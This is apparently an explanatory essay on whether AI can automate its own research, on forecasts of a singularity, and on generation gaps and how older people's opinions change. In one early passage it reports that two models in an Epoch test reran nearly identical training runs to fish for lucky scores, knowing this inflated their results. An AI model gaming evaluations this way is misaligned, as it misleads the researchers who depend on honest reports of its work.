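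Epoch AI tested the whole research cycle in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The test was whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time. Neither model had seen the human researchers' paper or had internet access. Each had to come up with an idea, program it, run experiments and write up the results.

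Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method got 35 percent of the human method's improvement, but it also made training much slower. After adjusting for that, Owen and Bye credited it with 15 percent, and even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help at all.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both acknowledged in their records that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A research team that has to check every result for this loses some of the time that AI saves.

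Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human paper during training, so they were no longer inventing the method. Even so, they failed to match it. This suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. The test covers only one discovery, though, and many human researchers given the same task would also fail to produce a publishable method. Owen and Bye think recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

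Hall and Myers found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but they mostly failed to choose better questions. TasteVal supplies the question, while Epoch's test supplied only a goal. Across these experiments, AI sped up several steps of research, but people still chose the direction and checked the results. That could shorten the research cycle considerably without fully automating it.

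For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's published methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If this holds for large models, an AI that invents better designs would speed up the part of the process that has contributed less, although AI can also help select and produce data.

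### In the singularity or on its eve?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made incompatible statements about whether the singularity has begun. In July 2026 he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In December he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Tom Sanders's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026).

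The statements make more sense if the word changed its meaning, because a single event can't begin in July and still be about to begin in December. ABC News took the first statement to mean that AI can now improve itself. In December, Altman was talking about models much more intelligent than people, with abilities that are hard to foresee. That is closer to Vinge's idea. AI already contributes to its own improvement, so the first statement could be true while the second remains a forecast.

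Altman can see unreleased models, but the company he runs benefits from excitement about them. The second interview is harder to dismiss as salesmanship, because in it he was not very confident that fully automated self-improvement would go well for people, and he wanted rules on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go".

In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, every author considered it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Before that update, even the author who expected such AI soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The update gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Either date would fall within Vinge's limit of 2030.

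Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman researchers through later stages of training. If so, the pretraining loss curve could flatten without delaying the arrival of such researchers.

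The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, he gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert, and a median date of 2040 for the automation of all work. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argued that better algorithms depend on experiments as well as researchers, so a sudden abundance of automated researchers would soon run short of computing power.

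TasteVal matters to this disagreement because better judgment lets a researcher get the same result from less computing. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability that improving judgment alone would keep AI progress accelerating rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called the substitution naive because it assumes that a trend on eight small problems will continue and will apply to the largest training runs. The other row of the table, on the quality of final results, gives more support to Erdil's position.

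Others expect a great acceleration but not a singularity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, which he called a "compressed 21st century". He rejected the idea that it would transform the world in days, because experiments take time, some data don't exist yet, and laws and habits slow the use of discoveries. His estimate of a tenfold speedup was a guess that allowed for these delays.

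William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reached a similar figure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by looking at research effort instead. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimated that the total thinking AI systems can do was growing more than 500 times as fast. Once this rivals the human total, the combined effort will grow much faster, which they thought could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade.

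The obvious objection is Bloom's finding that a 23-fold increase in American research effort brought no faster growth. But that increase took about eighty years, so ideas had time to become harder to find. A similar increase within a few years would produce a burst of progress before the rising difficulty slowed it. The size of the burst depends on how much of research is thinking, and AI has so far been most successful in fields such as mathematics and programming, where nearly all the work is thinking.

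### What if computing keeps getting cheaper?

The economist John Quiggin looks at demand for computing, which the forecasts of faster research mostly take for granted. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) republishes his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book with a new introduction about AI. He argues that the economic effect of cheaper computing depends on the elasticity of demand, which is how much more people buy relative to how much the price falls.

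If the price of computing halves and people buy twice as much, the elasticity is 1 and total spending stays the same. If they buy more than twice as much, computing's share of the economy grows. If they buy more than before but less than twice as much, its share shrinks even as its use rises. The table illustrates this for an economy of constant size that initially spends 5 percent of its income on computing.

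| Elasticity | Share after 10 halvings of price | Share after 20 halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25% | 0.3% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 20% | 80% |

A small difference in elasticity thus determines whether AI takes over the economy or becomes a minor expense. Quiggin says that the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. This is a problem for Kurzweil's second feedback, in which growing investment shortens the doubling time, because spending on computing can then grow only as fast as the economy.

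In a 2005 review, Quiggin described life in such an economy. People who worked with computers thought they were living through unprecedented change, but outside that field the pace had "slowed to a crawl". Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach Quiggin from its American publisher, about as long as a steamship would have taken to bring a book to his great-grandfather. He now thinks AI may follow the same course, transforming programming and mathematics but leaving many other activities largely unchanged. In that case society would benefit, but most of the money invested in data centers would be lost. In November 2026 he found this outcome a bit more plausible than a takeover of the economy, but said nobody could tell for certain.

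The argument's weakness is that elasticity may change as computers learn to do new things. For most of the period Quiggin describes, computers helped people do their jobs, so a company had limited use for more of them. If an AI system can do a whole job, demand could jump once its price drops below the worker's wage, because the company can then spend its payroll on computing. Quiggin accepts this, and writes that truly superintelligent agents would make AI grow fast enough to take over the economy. The past share of spending is therefore a good guide only while most jobs still need a person.

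## Does faster change drive generations further apart?

Henry Adams thought in 1904 that the old could no longer teach the young because the world was changing too fast. Later writers developed this into a broader claim about the generation gap, arguing that as change speeds up, parents and children grow up in worlds that have less and less in common.

### The argument in numbers

The argument has four steps:

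1. People form their sense of what is normal when they are young, and they mostly keep it.
2. Parents and children are young at different times, typically about 30 years apart.
3. The faster the world changes, the more it differs between those two times.
4. If change keeps speeding up, each generation therefore grows up further from its parents than they did from theirs.

The gap between generations widens only while the pace of change is rising. If the pace is high but steady, parents and children are far apart, but no further apart than the parents were from the grandparents.

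If the pace of change doubles every decade, as Kurzweil assumes, the gap widens very quickly. In the table, one year of change means the amount the world changed in 2000.

| Parent turns 20 | Child turns 20 | Change in between |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1970 | 1.6 years |
| 1970 | 2000 | 12.6 years |
| 2000 | 2030 | 101 years |

Each gap is eight times the one before, because thirty years contain three doublings.

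As change speeds up, a smaller age difference puts two people the same distance apart, so brothers and sisters would eventually be as far apart as parents and children used to be. A parent who turned 20 in 1970 and a child who turned 20 in 2000 are 12.6 years of change apart. From 2000, the same amount of change takes only nine calendar years. From 2020 it takes less than three, and from 2030 a year and a half. By then the time is roughly halving every decade, and from 2040 it would be about nine months.

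All of this assumes that people stop adapting after their youth. If adults instead absorb half of everything that changes after they turn 20, every gap is half as wide, but each is still eight times the last. To keep the gap from growing, the share of change that parents fail to absorb would have to shrink to an eighth of its previous size with each generation. Adaptation can therefore stop the gap from widening only if people get better at it as change speeds up.

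### What people keep from their youth

The sociologist Karl Mannheim gave the classic statement of the argument's first step in *The Problem of Generations* (1928). He thought that early impressions settle into a "natural view of the world" through which people interpret all later experience. Even someone who spends a lifetime rejecting their childhood beliefs still forms new ones in relation to them. Mannheim thought people begin to question things for themselves at around 17. He cited the linguist Antoine Meillet's claim that a person's speech doesn't change after 25 as a rough sign of when the deeper layers of their outlook become fixed. An adult who moves to a new country can deliberately adopt its customs but usually keeps the old accent.

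He also thought that successive generations always fight different opponents. Older people keep fighting something that shaped their youth but may not exist for younger people. This makes experience hard to teach, because the pupil isn't facing the problem the teacher learned to solve.

Mannheim supports the argument up to this point, but he didn't think faster change simply pushes the generations apart. In a static society, he wrote, the young adapt to the old, sometimes even trying to look older. As society becomes more dynamic, the old become more open to influence from the young. They may even adapt better in some matters than the middle-aged, who are not yet ready to give up their original approach. If he was right, people get better at adapting as change speeds up, as they must if the gap between generations is to stay stable.

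People of intermediate ages also reduce the friction. Mannheim recalled a thought experiment by the philosopher David Hume, in which human generations replace one another all at once, as butterflies do. Real people are born continuously, so the oldest seldom confront the youngest without anyone in between. Mannheim expected that in faster times young people would treat smaller and smaller changes as important, and that more intermediate outlooks would appear between the oldest and the newest. This resembles the shrinking age differences in the calculation, but it describes gradual differences instead of a sharp divide. Gradual differences are easier to live with, although the oldest and youngest can be just as far apart.

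He also did not think that people born in the same year automatically form a generation. Young people in Prussia and China around 1800 had no common experience, and Prussian peasants shared little with students in the towns until the wars against Napoleon drew both in. Even those who did share the experience split into opposing groups of romantic conservatives and liberal rationalists. Such a division within one age group can be deeper than the gap between parents and children.

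Mannheim drew on the intellectual history of Germany and France and made no measurements. He identified forces that widen the gap between generations and others that narrow it, but did not show which are stronger.

### Mead and Toffler in 1970

Two popular books of 1970 applied the idea to the upheavals of the 1960s. The anthropologist Margaret Mead (1970), in *Culture and Commitment*, distinguished three kinds of culture by who learns from whom:

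- In a **postfigurative** culture, children learn mainly from their elders. Change is so slow that grandparents can't imagine a newborn grandchild living differently from the way they did.
- In a **cofigurative** culture, both children and adults learn from people of their own age, such as schoolmates and fellow apprentices.
- In a **prefigurative** culture, adults learn from their children.

Mead considered small traditional societies postfigurative, and thought large civilizations had come to rely on cofigurative learning to cope with change. She believed her own time was entering the prefigurative stage. According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Mead, Margaret*, she regarded this shift as irreversible and attributed it to technology, population growth and damage to the environment.

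Kirkus Reviews summarized her message as a call for the elders of Western society to give power to the young and work out the future together with them. She didn't conclude that the generations must lose touch. In her account, faster change leads children to teach their parents, and a family that does this is still in close contact. But the young can only teach what they know. A teenager can show a grandparent how a new device works and may have no idea how it will affect a marriage or a career over forty years.

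In *Future Shock*, the journalist Alvin Toffler (1970) described the stress and disorientation of people who have to absorb too much change in too short a time. He divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each. People spent some 650 of these in caves, and most of the goods in daily use in 1970 dated from the last one. He compared this disorientation to the culture shock of a traveler abroad, but without the option of going home.

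Toffler's mechanism differs from Mannheim's because overload can affect people of any age, so it would lead more directly to strain across society than to division between generations. He supported it with research by the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who found that people who had been through many major life changes were more likely to fall ill. But the changes they counted were mostly events such as bereavement, divorce and moving house, which also happen in societies where technology is not changing.

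### The shrinking present

The German philosopher Hermann Lübbe described acceleration as a shortening of the present, by which he meant the period over which past experience remains a reliable guide to what will happen next. In *Im Zug der Zeit* (1992), he argued that science, art, the economy, politics and law were all changing faster, so working and living conditions stayed stable for shorter periods. The present in this sense would shorten if parents' advice about choosing a career went from holding good for forty years to being out of date by the time their children finished school.

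In *Terrorists and High-Speed Surfers*, the sociologist Hartmut Rosa (2011) combined Lübbe's idea with the length of a generation. He distinguished three speeds of social change and illustrated them with work and family.

| Pace of change | Work | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than a generation | Sons inherit their fathers' occupations | The household keeps its form for centuries |
| About one generation | Each person chooses an occupation for life | Each couple founds a family that lasts as long as they do |
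| Faster than a generation | People change jobs repeatedly | People often have several partners in succession |

Rosa placed the move from the slowest pace to the middle one between about 1750 and 1830. Generations alive at the same time can share experience covering about 80 to 100 years. Once major changes took less time than that, grandparents began to expect their grandchildren's lives to differ from their own. Rosa thought the fastest pace became dominant after 1989, with the end of the Cold War and the spread of the internet.

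His scheme suggests that the generation gap could narrow again when change is very fast. At the middle pace, each generation settles into its own way of life and keeps it, so parents and children differ sharply. At the fastest pace, parents can't keep theirs. A parent who has retrained twice and a child starting a first job both have to learn the same new systems, and the parent may differ as much from their own younger self as from the child.

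The evidence for the third stage is mixed. Rosa cites the sociologist Richard Sennett's observation that an American with a degree changes jobs eleven times in forty years. But job changes have not clearly become more frequent. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median American employee had been with their current employer for 3.5 years in 1983 and 3.9 years in 2024, although an aging workforce explains part of the increase. The American divorce rate has fallen since about 1980.

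The dates are also uncertain. Bart Zantvoort, summarizing Rosa on the *Journal of the History of Ideas* blog, ends the middle period around 1970, about twenty years earlier than Rosa does. More precise dating is hard without a unit of social change. In *What Is Social Acceleration?*, Rosa notes that the historian Peter Laslett distinguished nineteen kinds of social change but had to rely on impressions when he asked whether they were accelerating. Rosa concedes that the claim of unprecedented speed therefore has no solid basis, and he proposes the shrinking present as a better measure.

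### Piet Hut's crossing

The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2018), in *A Challenge for Humanity*, arrived at a similar idea from physics. A person can carry a cup of coffee across a room without spilling it if each step takes much longer than the coffee takes to slosh from side to side. When the two times become similar, the coffee spills. Hut compared the time society takes to change with the thirty years between parents and children. He wrote that farming spread over thousands of years, and that trains and airplanes also took much longer than a generation to become part of ordinary life. He dated the first time in history that such change took less than a generation to about 2000, give or take a decade, citing Facebook, Twitter and the smartphone, which had changed daily life within about ten years.

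Hut thought this explained why young people are anxious as they see their role models crumble, and why adults are disoriented when their occupations disappear. He also connected it to the appeal of populist politicians who idealize the past. He suggested that people really miss "the past rate of change".

A date as late as 2000 is hard to defend. According to figures Rosa takes from the anthropologist Thomas Hylland Eriksen, television reached 50 million people in 13 years, decades before the smartphone. Politics had changed even faster. A German born in 1900 had lived under an emperor, a republic, a dictatorship and a military occupation before turning 50. Lübbe was 16 when the navy conscripted him in 1943, and the beliefs he had grown up with collapsed two years later.

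Hut gave no data for the link to nostalgic politics, and in the 1930s Europe already had plenty of leaders who promised to restore lost greatness. His coffee cup analogy also works best near the crossing. An object shaken much faster than its natural rhythm hardly responds, so the analogy gives no reason to think that even faster change would do more damage.

But the suggestion that people get used to a rate of change usefully alters the first step of the argument. Someone who grew up amid rapid change may find it normal, and would then fall behind only when the pace rises well beyond that of their youth.

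### The 1997 thread

In September 1997, 18-year-old Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for such a generation gap on the mailing list of the Extropians, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Damien Sullivan had warned that most people would find the singularity horrifying. Yudkowsky replied, in the thread "Singularity: Generation gap", that he found it "warm and cozy". He had used a computer since he was about seven, and once caught himself dragging a finger across a printed paragraph to select it. He had grown up in a computer world where the only constant was that everything got faster. He suggested that people who meet computers before a certain age may be able to accept them as persons, while older people learn to use them only as tools.

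Sullivan, who was 22, asked which generation he was supposed to belong to. He wrote that he was quite comfortable with computers and also afraid of being wiped out. Yudkowsky traced such fears to xenophobia. He said drivers aren't frightened of their cars, even though a crash at 60 miles an hour would kill them, because they are used to speed. The comparison works against him, since getting used to speed doesn't make a crash less deadly. Eric Watt Forste added that fear can come from experience. Being robbed at knifepoint had taught him that some things really are out to get you.

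Others doubted that age mattered so much. Dan Clemmensen was 47 and had met his first computer at 20, yet he considered the singularity inevitable and was optimistic about it. Science fiction had interested him in the future since he was about nine. Yudkowsky then claimed only that his generation, or the next, might find the idea more natural and less shocking. Sullivan agreed that the young would be more comfortable with computers, but judged from his acquaintances at the California Institute of Technology that singularity enthusiasts were a tiny fraction even of young people.

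Clemmensen and Yudkowsky agreed about the singularity despite being 29 years apart in age, but Sullivan and Yudkowsky did not, though they were only four years apart. Their exchange shows how easily a difference in interests can be mistaken for a difference in age, but a few messages between enthusiasts are not enough to measure a generation gap.

Sandberg recalled a lecture in which a colleague wondered who could adapt to nearly infinite change. The answer was the computer generation, or perhaps its children, "who will scare their parents".

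### Yudkowsky's change of view

Yudkowsky lost his confidence in the early 2000s, when he concluded that an artificial mind more intelligent than people would be extremely dangerous unless its makers could give it the right goals, which he came to see as a very hard problem. In a 2008 essay, "Raised in Technophilia", he traced his earlier attitude to his upbringing. His father used to say that under the present system the government would have banned cars to protect saddle makers, and he had read the technology enthusiast Jerry Pournelle at nine. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for stopping the development of superhuman AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that he was debating the future of AI with Sandberg and other veterans of the mailing list in January 2026.

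Yudkowsky changed his mind in his early twenties because of an argument about what superhumanly intelligent machines would do, so a dislike of change that came with age doesn't explain it. He only turned 47, Clemmensen's age in the 1997 thread, in September 2026. He still finds the idea of superhuman intelligence natural, but his later view is close to the fear of being wiped out that Sullivan had expressed in 1997. Childhood may have set Yudkowsky's first reaction, as Mannheim would expect, but it didn't determine his later view.

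### Shock levels and *Rainbows End*

In 1999 Yudkowsky published a scale of "future shock levels", named after Toffler's book. A person at level 0 is comfortable with everyday technology. Level 1 includes virtual reality, and level 2 includes medical immortality and major genetic engineering. Level 3 includes human-equivalent AI and copying minds into computers, and level 4 includes the singularity. He advised against presenting anyone with an idea more than one level above their own, because they might believe it but would be frightened by it.

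In an October 2000 email, Yudkowsky complained that people were using the scale to measure what fascinated them, when he had meant it to measure what they could take in stride. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *shock levels are point estimates* adds that being comfortable with an idea is different from believing in it. The commenter, who used to believe in the singularity, can still discuss the wildest scenario calmly without expecting it to happen.

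Yudkowsky described the people at each level of his scale by their interests, such as readers of *Wired* at level 1 and science-fiction fans at level 2, and didn't mention their age. This description fits the thread better than his original theory did. People of every age can also move up the scale. Talking with a machine was once material for science fiction, and within a few years of ChatGPT's release hundreds of millions of adults were doing it every week.

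Vernor Vinge explored the same question in his novel *Rainbows End* (2006), set around 2025. Its hero, Robert Gu, is a famous poet in his seventies whom doctors have brought back from advanced Alzheimer's disease. He is physically rejuvenated but many years out of date. He has to attend high school, where he and other old people who are retraining learn alongside teenagers to use computers built into clothing and contact lenses. His granddaughter knows far more about this world than he does. A teenage classmate, Juan Orozco, teaches him to use the equipment, and Gu teaches Juan to write.

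This is Mead's third kind of culture with some of the first kind left in it, because each generation still has something to teach the other. Some of Gu's elderly friends instead plot against a project that shreds a university library's books to scan them. Vinge divided the old by their willingness to start again, and assumed that medicine would make them young enough to do so. No such treatment for Alzheimer's exists, and a novel can't show how most people would behave, but this one does show that the widening-gap argument assumes age will keep limiting people's ability to start again.

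### Has the gap actually widened?

If the pace of change had doubled every decade since 1970, the gap between parents and children would now be nearly fifty times as wide as when Mead and Toffler wrote. There is no sign of growth on that scale. According to the Pew Research Center, 74 percent of Americans told pollsters in 1969 that there was a generation gap, and 79 percent said so in 2009. A yes-or-no question can't measure how wide the gap is, but a sixteenfold increase over those forty years should have been obvious in other ways.

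The assumption that change is speeding up may be wrong, because the largest material changes came early. Rosa notes that top travel speeds rose from about 15 kilometers an hour to over 1,000, and that the Atlantic crossing fell from weeks to about six hours. Nearly all of that had happened by 1970. Robert Gordon's growth rates for the United States also suggest a slowdown. Output per hour grows by about 130 percent in thirty years at the 1920 to 1970 rate, but by about 60 percent at the rate since then. By this measure, the gap between Americans and their parents was wider for those who turned 20 in 1970 than for those who turned 20 in 2000.

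Output per hour doesn't measure people's outlook, though. A smartphone adds less to output per hour than an electric motor did, but it may do more to change how teenagers make friends. Rosa also points out that faster processors don't by themselves change habits or relationships. So the thousandfold improvements in Kurzweil's charts don't imply thousandfold differences between childhoods.

Adults also keep learning, and they now have more reason to. A worker whose employer changes its software every few years can't rely on what she learned at 20. Continued learning narrows the skills gap between generations, but it may do little to change the deeper habits Mannheim described, which form early and tend to persist, as immigrants' accents do.

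Shared media have a less certain effect. Grandparents and grandchildren often own the same phones and use the same apps, which lets them talk every day across any distance. But the apps show each user different material, whereas a family in 1970 watched the same news broadcast even if they argued about it.

Older people may find AI easier to take up than earlier computers, because they can ask for what they want in ordinary language. People of all ages also first met chatbots at about the same time. But children born in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, are growing up with them. These children will reach Mannheim's age of 17 in 2039, and nobody can compare their settled view of the world with their parents' before then.

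## Do older people turn against change as it speeds up?

People who expect the generation gap to widen often add that older people will turn against change as it speeds up. That can mean they will be slow to adopt new things, worried about them, or reactionary. For example, a retired teacher who has never tried a chatbot is slow to adopt if she just hasn't got around to it, and in two years she may use one every day. She is worried if she thinks chatbots will do harm, whether or not she uses them. She is reactionary only if she wants to go back to life before chatbots.

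These attitudes don't have to go together. A programmer who works with AI all day may be very worried about it, and someone who has never used it may not object to it.

The prediction also includes a change in people's attitudes. Older people may have been warier of change than the young even in centuries when little changed, so the prediction is supported only if their opposition grows as change speeds up.

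### Age, cohort and period effects

Opinions can differ between age groups, or change over time, for three reasons:

- An **age effect** comes from how old people are. Parents of small children may think differently about schools than they did at 20.
- A **cohort effect** comes from when people were born. Those who grew up during a war may stay anxious about war all their lives.
- A **period effect** comes from what is happening to everyone at the time, such as a recession or the release of ChatGPT.

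One survey can't separate these effects. Everyone who was 70 in 2024 was born around 1954. If 70-year-olds worry about AI more than 25-year-olds do, the cause may be their age, in which case the 25-year-olds will worry more as they get older. It may instead be a childhood without computers, in which case the worry will fade as that generation dies. A single survey also can't show a period effect, because that requires comparing different years.

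Repeating the survey helps less than one might expect, because the three quantities are linked:

year of survey = year of birth + age

Suppose that in every survey, each additional year of age is associated with 0.3 percentage points more worry, and that 70-year-olds are equally worried in every survey. This could happen because each year of aging adds 0.3 points. The figures would be the same if aging had no effect, each later year of birth lowered worry by 0.3 points, and events raised everyone's worry by 0.3 points a year. In that case, the 70-year-olds in each new survey would be less worried because they were born later, but events would raise their worry by the same amount.

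When trends are this steady, more data of the same kind can't settle the question. Interviewing the same people repeatedly, in a panel study, shows who has changed their mind, but they all get older as the world changes. Sudden changes are more informative because people age slowly. If opinion jumps within two or three years, aging can't be the main cause.

### Do people become more conservative?

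Most research on aging and opinion deals with politics and social questions. Johnathan Peterson, Kevin Smith and John Hibbing (2020) used a survey that followed American high-school seniors from 1965 to 1997, when they were about 50. Most of their political attitudes were very stable. When people did change, liberals were more likely to become conservatives than conservatives were to become liberals.

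American politics as a whole moved to the right during part of that time, so the researchers compared the panel with national averages. But they followed only one graduating class, whose members had not yet reached old age.

The economist Sam Peltzman found a stronger drift, as Chicago Booth's *There Are Two Americas, and Age Is the Divider* reports. He used data from 1974 to 2018 from the General Social Survey, which interviews American adults. The survey usually interviews different people each time, so he used synthetic cohorts, for example comparing 25-year-olds in one survey with 35-year-olds ten years later. He scored people who called themselves liberal as −1, moderates as 0 and conservatives as +1. The average rose with age, and by retirement age people leaned conservative as much as young adults leaned liberal.

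The same survey also contains contrary evidence. In *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes*, Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007) analyzed 25 rounds of it from 1972 to 2004, using answers to specific questions instead of the labels people gave themselves. They separated two ways a society's opinion can change: older people die and younger ones with different views replace them, or members of the same cohort change their views.

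*Old Dogs, New Opinions* (Conner, 2008) used data on 46,510 adults and found that views changed within cohorts, both among people aged 60 and over and among those aged 18 to 39. The change was often larger in the older group, and it was usually toward tolerance. The questions dealt with women and Black Americans, the rights of unpopular groups such as communists and atheists, and personal matters such as divorce and the right to die. On free speech for unpopular groups, the older people became more tolerant while those under 40 became less so.

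Part of this was catching up, which is different from turning against change. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) points out that many older people had started with much more conservative views, so they had further to move. Older people did become more conservative about premarital sex and divorce, but so did the young.

Older Americans became more tolerant and also more likely to call themselves conservative, perhaps because people judge the word against the society around them. Someone whose views become a little more liberal while the country's become much more liberal may reasonably feel more conservative than before. That can't be the whole explanation, because on many questions older people's views were moving faster. The label probably also reflects subjects that Danigelis and his coauthors left out, such as taxes.

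*In the Countries of the Old* (Cutler, Hardy and Danigelis, 2018), a later study by the same three researchers, combined the American surveys with the European Social Surveys from 2002 to 2012 and adjusted for changes in the makeup of each cohort. The adjustment matters because people with less education tend to die younger and to be less tolerant, so a cohort can appear to become more tolerant even if none of its members has changed their mind.

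In these surveys, opinions changed in every cohort, more often in a liberal direction than a conservative one. Older cohorts often moved in the same direction as younger ones and at a similar rate, sometimes fast enough to narrow the gap between them. Period effects seemed to dominate. This is good evidence against the idea that an aging population stops social change. It is weaker evidence about how people would respond to much faster change, because the surveys don't compare slow periods with fast ones.

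### How often do adults change their minds?

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions from panels of the General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014. The same people answered each question three times over four years. A different answer the second time may be a real change of mind, but it may also reflect a passing mood or a misread question. To separate these, Kiley and Vaisey tested whether the changes lasted, using the formula

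predicted third answer = *α* + *β* × [*φ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*) × first answer]

Here *α* is a constant and *β* measures how consistent people's answers are. The important number is *φ*, which is 0.5 if people only waver around settled views, because the first two answers then predict the third equally well. It approaches 1 if people change their minds for good, because the first answer then doesn't help predict the third once the second is known.

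One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If they had only been wavering, about half (129) would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The difference is 18 people, or 0.8 percent of the sample. *φ* for this question was 0.62, higher than for most questions.

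Answers to forty percent of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. On most questions, less than 1 percent of people made a lasting change in their views within two years, and the share never exceeded 5 percent. On a few, including whether other people can be trusted, only people aged 30 or younger showed lasting change. But on eight questions, older people changed more than younger ones. One of these was whether aging parents should live with their children, which many people may not think about until their own parents are old.

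If a different 0.8 percent of people change their minds every two years, 16 percent will have changed after forty years. This may help explain why longer studies find more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six long-running panels, notes growing evidence that people's attitudes change after major life transitions. Its model allows for both strong early influences and later change.

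Kiley and Vaisey also acknowledge that their method misses change in which everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, because the constant *α* absorbs the whole shift. The method could therefore miss much of the general move toward tolerance that Danigelis and his coauthors found.

The closest tests of the effect of speed are gay rights and marijuana, two subjects on which public opinion moved quickly. All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change among individuals, and the question on gay marriage showed some of the most. Support for legalizing marijuana also rose considerably, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak signs that individuals had changed their minds and attributed the rise mainly to younger people replacing older ones. The method may have missed some individual change on marijuana, for the reason just given. Even so, the two cases suggest that adults can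 keep up with fast change on some subjects but not others.

People can also become reactionary without changing their views. Many American states banned interracial marriage until the Supreme Court struck down the bans in 1967. An American who supported such a ban in 1965 was often defending existing law. In 1972, holding the same opinion meant wanting to bring the ban back. Kiley and Vaisey report that more than 40 percent of American adults still supported a ban that year. About three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question.

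In the most plausible version of the prediction about older people, adults seldom change their views, so faster change leaves more of them defending arrangements that no longer exist, even though aging has not made them more hostile to change. But this applies only to changes that people disliked from the start. A 60-year-old has no old opinion of chatbots to defend if there were none when they were 50.

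### Does science wait for its opponents to die?

The physicist Max Planck thought that older people resist new ideas even in science, where evidence should persuade people of any age. He wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" that is used to it, rather than because it convinces those opponents.

Other scientists had said similar things. In a passage that Nintil quotes, Charles Darwin looked to "young and rising naturalists" for support. His defender Thomas Huxley joked that men of science ought to be strangled on their sixtieth birthday, before age hardened them against new truths.

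The reception of Darwin's own theory doesn't support this. The philosopher David Hull and his colleagues Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) studied what scientists wrote about evolution in the ten years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. According to Hektoen International, a study of 78 scientists over those years found that age had no influence on whether they accepted the theory. It also mentions research that found older geologists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, earlier than younger ones did.

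The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin note in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) that tests have given little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. They suggest that ignoring a successful revolution may put any scientist at too great a disadvantage. Resistance might be easier in ordinary science, where no single discovery settles a dispute and scientists compete over which ideas deserve attention.

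The economists therefore looked at what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies. Of the 12,935 eminent life scientists on their list, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. A computer program identified each scientist's fields by comparing the words and keywords of published articles. They then matched these fields with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive and compared how the two groups changed.

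After a scientist's death, former collaborators published less in the field and other researchers published more. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that articles by non-collaborators increased by 8.6 percent on average. The new articles were unusually likely to become highly cited. They drew on different earlier research, and many came from scientists who had not worked in the field before.

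Outsiders apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a prominent scientist. The leading scientists don't seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. After a leading scientist died, close collaborators could still keep newcomers away, especially if those collaborators influenced funding or publication.

This supports part of Planck's remark, because new ideas did enter a field more easily after a leading scientist died. But it is evidence about eminence, and only indirectly about age. The study compared fields whose star had died with fields whose star was still alive, so it can't show whether a star of 65 discourages newcomers more than a star of 45. It also doesn't show that the scientists who died had opposed the new ideas. The increase of 8.6 percent suggests that most outside research was already going ahead while they were alive.

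Older people tend to hold more of the senior positions, so their presence can slow change even when they are as open to it as anyone else. An organization can reduce this effect by rotating its leaders, but it could do little if aging itself made people resist change.

### Worry about AI

AI is a better test than most social questions because it has changed so fast. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives the percentages who were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

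| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Gap between oldest and youngest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 12 points |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 16 points |
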